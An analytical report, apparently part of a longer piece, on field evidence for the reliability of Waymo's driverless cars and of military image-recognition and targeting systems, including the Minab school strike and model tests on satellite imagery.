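The treaty's members met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions need consensus, so the meeting did not open treaty negotiations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that work will continue for another two years. The members aim to develop a possible set of rules by 2028, but have not agreed whether those rules will be binding.

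## What use on the road and in war has shown

Records of actual use are stronger evidence of how a system performs than tests and approvals, which can only predict it. These records are far more complete for cars than for weapons. American developers must report the crashes of their driverless cars, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Armed forces announce how many targets they have struck, but there is no public count of how often their software picked out the wrong object.

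### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. About 3 of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

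The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

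The pedestrian figures bear most directly on image recognition, but they don't give the detector's miss rate, because a car can hit a pedestrian it has detected, or fail to detect one without hitting anyone. The number of pedestrians who crossed the cars' paths is also unknown. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, the cars drove for about 18 million hours. If a pedestrian was in a car's path once every 100 hours, about one encounter in 26,000 led to an injury crash, compared with one in 2.6 million if it happened once an hour.

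Rear-end crashes fell the least. In some of them, a driver may have run into a Waymo that had braked unnecessarily, which is the typical harm from a false alarm. The published table can't confirm this, because it counts crashes regardless of fault and does not show whether the Waymo was in front or behind.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

The human crash rate comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo scales up the police count to include them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent on dense city streets.

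The first adjustment increases Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers. Without it, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human *crashes* per mile would understate the human rate by almost half.

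One objection is that the human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Those are fair reasons, but the result shows only that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than average drivers in those places. It doesn't show that they meet the standard of a careful and competent driver, which British law, for example, requires.

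The comparison also has gaps. It doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The EU's indicative limit for automated vehicles works out at one death per 500 million kilometres, and Waymo's cars have driven about 437 million. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit.

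### An independent check

A company that analyses its own record has an interest in the result, so a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is valuable. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, only 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

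By this count, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is almost the same. The results for all reportable crashes varied widely by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

San Francisco looks much better in Waymo's data, with 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash. Waymo's weighting towards busy streets probably also contributes to the difference, because it raises the human crash rate most in a city where some districts are much more dangerous than others.

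Nobody can make the same calculation for other American driverless fleets, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo discloses it voluntarily. The good record therefore covers only Waymo's cars and is not evidence about a rival with different sensors and software.

### Failures to see and failures to decide

Waymo recalled its software several times between December 2025 and November 2026. The filings help separate failures of perception from failures in what the car did with correct information:

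| Event | What the car had recognised | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, from September 2025 | The bus, since the car slowed or stopped | It set off again while the bus was still loading |
| Flooded road, 20 April 2026 | The water | It slowed down but drove on |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not the closure signs | It drove past them into roadworks |
| Roadworks near San Francisco, 18 May 2026 | Unclear | It drove between cones into closed lanes |
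| Police officer directing traffic | The officer, until something blocked the view | It did not stay stopped |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the school-bus problem to an August 2025 software update that introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The rule about blocking buses had not caused this problem before. The detector was working, so testing it alone could not have revealed the error.

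Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but most of the known school bus violations happened after that. A year later, the US regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

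In one of the later cases, a person made the decisive mistake. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The flood incident was a failure of decision-making. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars may drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

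The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo followed a police officer's directions, something then hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The case involves both perception and decision-making. No sensor can see through an obstruction, so the car needed to remember the instruction, as several production cars already do with speed limit signs.

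In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the child reported minor injuries. The NTSB gives the car's speed as 17 mph and says it braked, so it had detected something before the impact. A car needs nearly 9 metres to stop from that speed, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². Whether the Waymo should have avoided the child depends on how far away the child was when first visible, which is for the federal investigations to determine.

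### Construction zones and the freeway suspension

The clearest evidence of recognition failures comes from roadworks for Waymo's cars, from glare and fog for Tesla's, and from smoke for Zoox's. Six times in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo says that in the May incidents the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

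A car could detect every cone correctly and still fail to recognise a closed lane. It also has to work out which side of the line of cones is closed, even though its map shows the lane as open.

Waymo stopped its freeway service, changed the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the vehicle when it detected a possible one. But the problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

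On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. These two incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other cities the same day, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

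California's DMV will lift its freeway ban on Waymo's robotaxis once the company shows that its corrections work. The DMV noted that the November incidents in construction zones happened despite corrections Waymo made after similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

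These incidents came in groups, as one would expect when every car runs the same software. There were five in Phoenix on one day, seven near San Francisco on another, and three together on 5 November. Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, but one driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it at the same cones.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if they were independent, the absence of injuries would be compatible with up to a 24% chance of injury in each incident.

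The incidents are consistent with the crash record, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and the published data end in June. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can also hide a danger confined to one kind of place, so road workers may still be at risk even if intersections are safer.

### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for military systems are old. They come from Pentagon data on Maven, the US military's targeting software, that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

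Those figures mean 40 errors per 100 objects for the software and 16 for the analysts, but they do not show the kind of error. If Maven missed 40 tanks in 100, analysts who looked only at its boxes would never see those 40, whereas if it mislabelled 40 objects, they could correct some of the labels. The figures also do not give the number of false alarms in a wide search, which depends on how rare the targets are.

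The figures are for software that is at least two years old, and detectors have improved since. Military Times still relied on these figures when it reported on the war in Iran in 2026.

Military use of image recognition has grown much faster than public evidence of its reliability. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, including in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. It argues that the military has adopted newer language models faster than anyone can test them under real conditions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Arms Control Association) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days. The White House called all of them legitimate, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings.

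An error rate of 1% would mean that 130 of those strikes hit the wrong object. Nobody outside the military can say whether the rate is higher or lower, or how many of the errors began with image recognition. Calculating an error rate would require a list of strikes, an independent finding on what each hit, and a record of what the software had proposed.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian drones with visual terminal guidance follow a target that a person has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would reduce the number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to between one and two.

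This estimate does not come from a published trial, and it does not measure recognition accuracy. Much of the gain comes from defeating jamming, and a hit means only that the drone struck what it was following. If the operator chose the wrong vehicle, good guidance makes that mistake more likely to be fatal.

Finding targets automatically is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no number of trials, but he sells such systems and has little reason to understate their performance. He considers the systems effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

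The two estimates are compatible because they cover different steps. If software finds 45% of the vehicles in an area, and one drone is sent at each of those with a 75% success rate, the drones would hit about a third of all the vehicles. Better guidance would not help with the 55% that the software missed.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the decision to strike to a person. One reason, according to a developer interviewed by UNN, is that a system error on a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone against civilians or its own side. The developer said an operator should therefore first guide the drone to the target area.

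Some long-range weapons use image recognition to find a place rather than identify a target. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company's software compares the camera's view with a map to make the final correction. This can bring a weapon to the right coordinates without satellite navigation, but it cannot show whether the building there is still what the planners think it is.

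### The Swedish trial

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. BAE Systems Bofors built the drone and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

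The Swedish drone's flight showed that a small aircraft can carry software for the whole sequence from detection to attack. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, also chooses its own targets, but it searches for and attacks radar transmitters, which it can identify by their signals. The Swedish drone had to recognise a vehicle in an image.

One success is almost no evidence of reliability, since a drone that fails 19 times in 20 still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its only flight. The drone also kept its radio link throughout, so the pilot could have stepped in. The most important test would cut the link and put civilian lorries and decoys among the targets.

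### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Officials told reporters that US investigators have attributed the strike to American forces, but the Pentagon has not published the full investigation.

Reports differ on how many people the strike killed. Iran says that at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Military Times gives the same total, citing UN and Iranian officials, and reports that more than 100 of the dead were under 12. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), published 11 days after the strike, counted 165 dead, including 110 schoolgirls. Two lower figures cover only children, 123 in Outlook India and about 120 in The Decoder's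 *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its compound. A wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own entrance, a playground, sports markings and a website.

The American target database still listed the site as military. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database, so the warning never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times, adds that the imagery used was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late.

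Several groups then reviewed the target, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, following Bloomberg's account of the investigation, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. The reviewers all worked from the same wrong record, so additional reviewers gave little extra protection, just as a second detector adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

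Planners also had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets after negotiations collapsed. US Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the Minab site. A separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

Officials told reporters that staff relied heavily on Maven, and that some expected it to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that others are responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Both accounts may be accurate. If staff believed Maven checked its sources but it had no such function, nobody was checking them. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

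### Why the reporting does not show an image-recognition error

The published accounts of the Minab strike trace the target to a record that people had made years earlier, with a location and an out-of-date description. None describes a network examining a picture of the school and labelling it as a military building, as an image-recognition error would require. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thinks the missile almost certainly flew to coordinates it had been given, in which case it hit the place its users intended to hit.

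Maven did help prioritise targets, and it combined data for the process. Military Times reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, ranked the targets. But ranking a false record is a different failure from misreading an image. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school, though the full investigation could still change that conclusion.

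Image recognition might have prevented the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software that compares satellite images taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone did. They would have needed a reason for doubt, and their outdated information gave them none. Running the software automatically on every target would remove the need for a reviewer to suspect a problem first, but someone would still have to examine all the harmless changes it flagged.

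Some targeting experts suggest comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. This check is simpler and needs no image recognition.

### Vision-language models and the same school

Newer pictures would have helped at Minab only if a person or software had interpreted them correctly. In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested general-purpose vision-language models on satellite images of that part of southern Iran, some taken as recently as 2025. It asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as one in 22 of its 32 runs, the most of any model, and OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

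The 32 runs show how consistently a model answers a question about one site, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would mark other schools. The site is also unusually hard because a real base is next door. A zero doesn't show that a model recognised the school, because a model that tends not to name targets would leave it out either way. To measure recognition, a tester would need to count how many schools and how many bases the model marked across many examples of each.

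Vals also used synthetic drone images designed to resemble Ukraine. Models from several companies, including Google, xAI and DeepSeek, sometimes labelled civilians or civilian objects as military targets. Across the tests, some mistakes involved ambulances and surrendering soldiers. A person with the same picture could often avoid these mistakes, unlike a mistake about a building whose use has changed without any visible sign.

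The experiment left out legal checks, human review and the special model versions that some governments use, so it does not show how often a real targeting process would make these mistakes. Anthropic said that the test assessed Claude's image recognition rather than its competence in any real operation, that such uses break its rules, and that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses Vals simulated and suspends accounts that break its rules. Both companies said they were developing further safeguards. Google said its models are not designed for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply.
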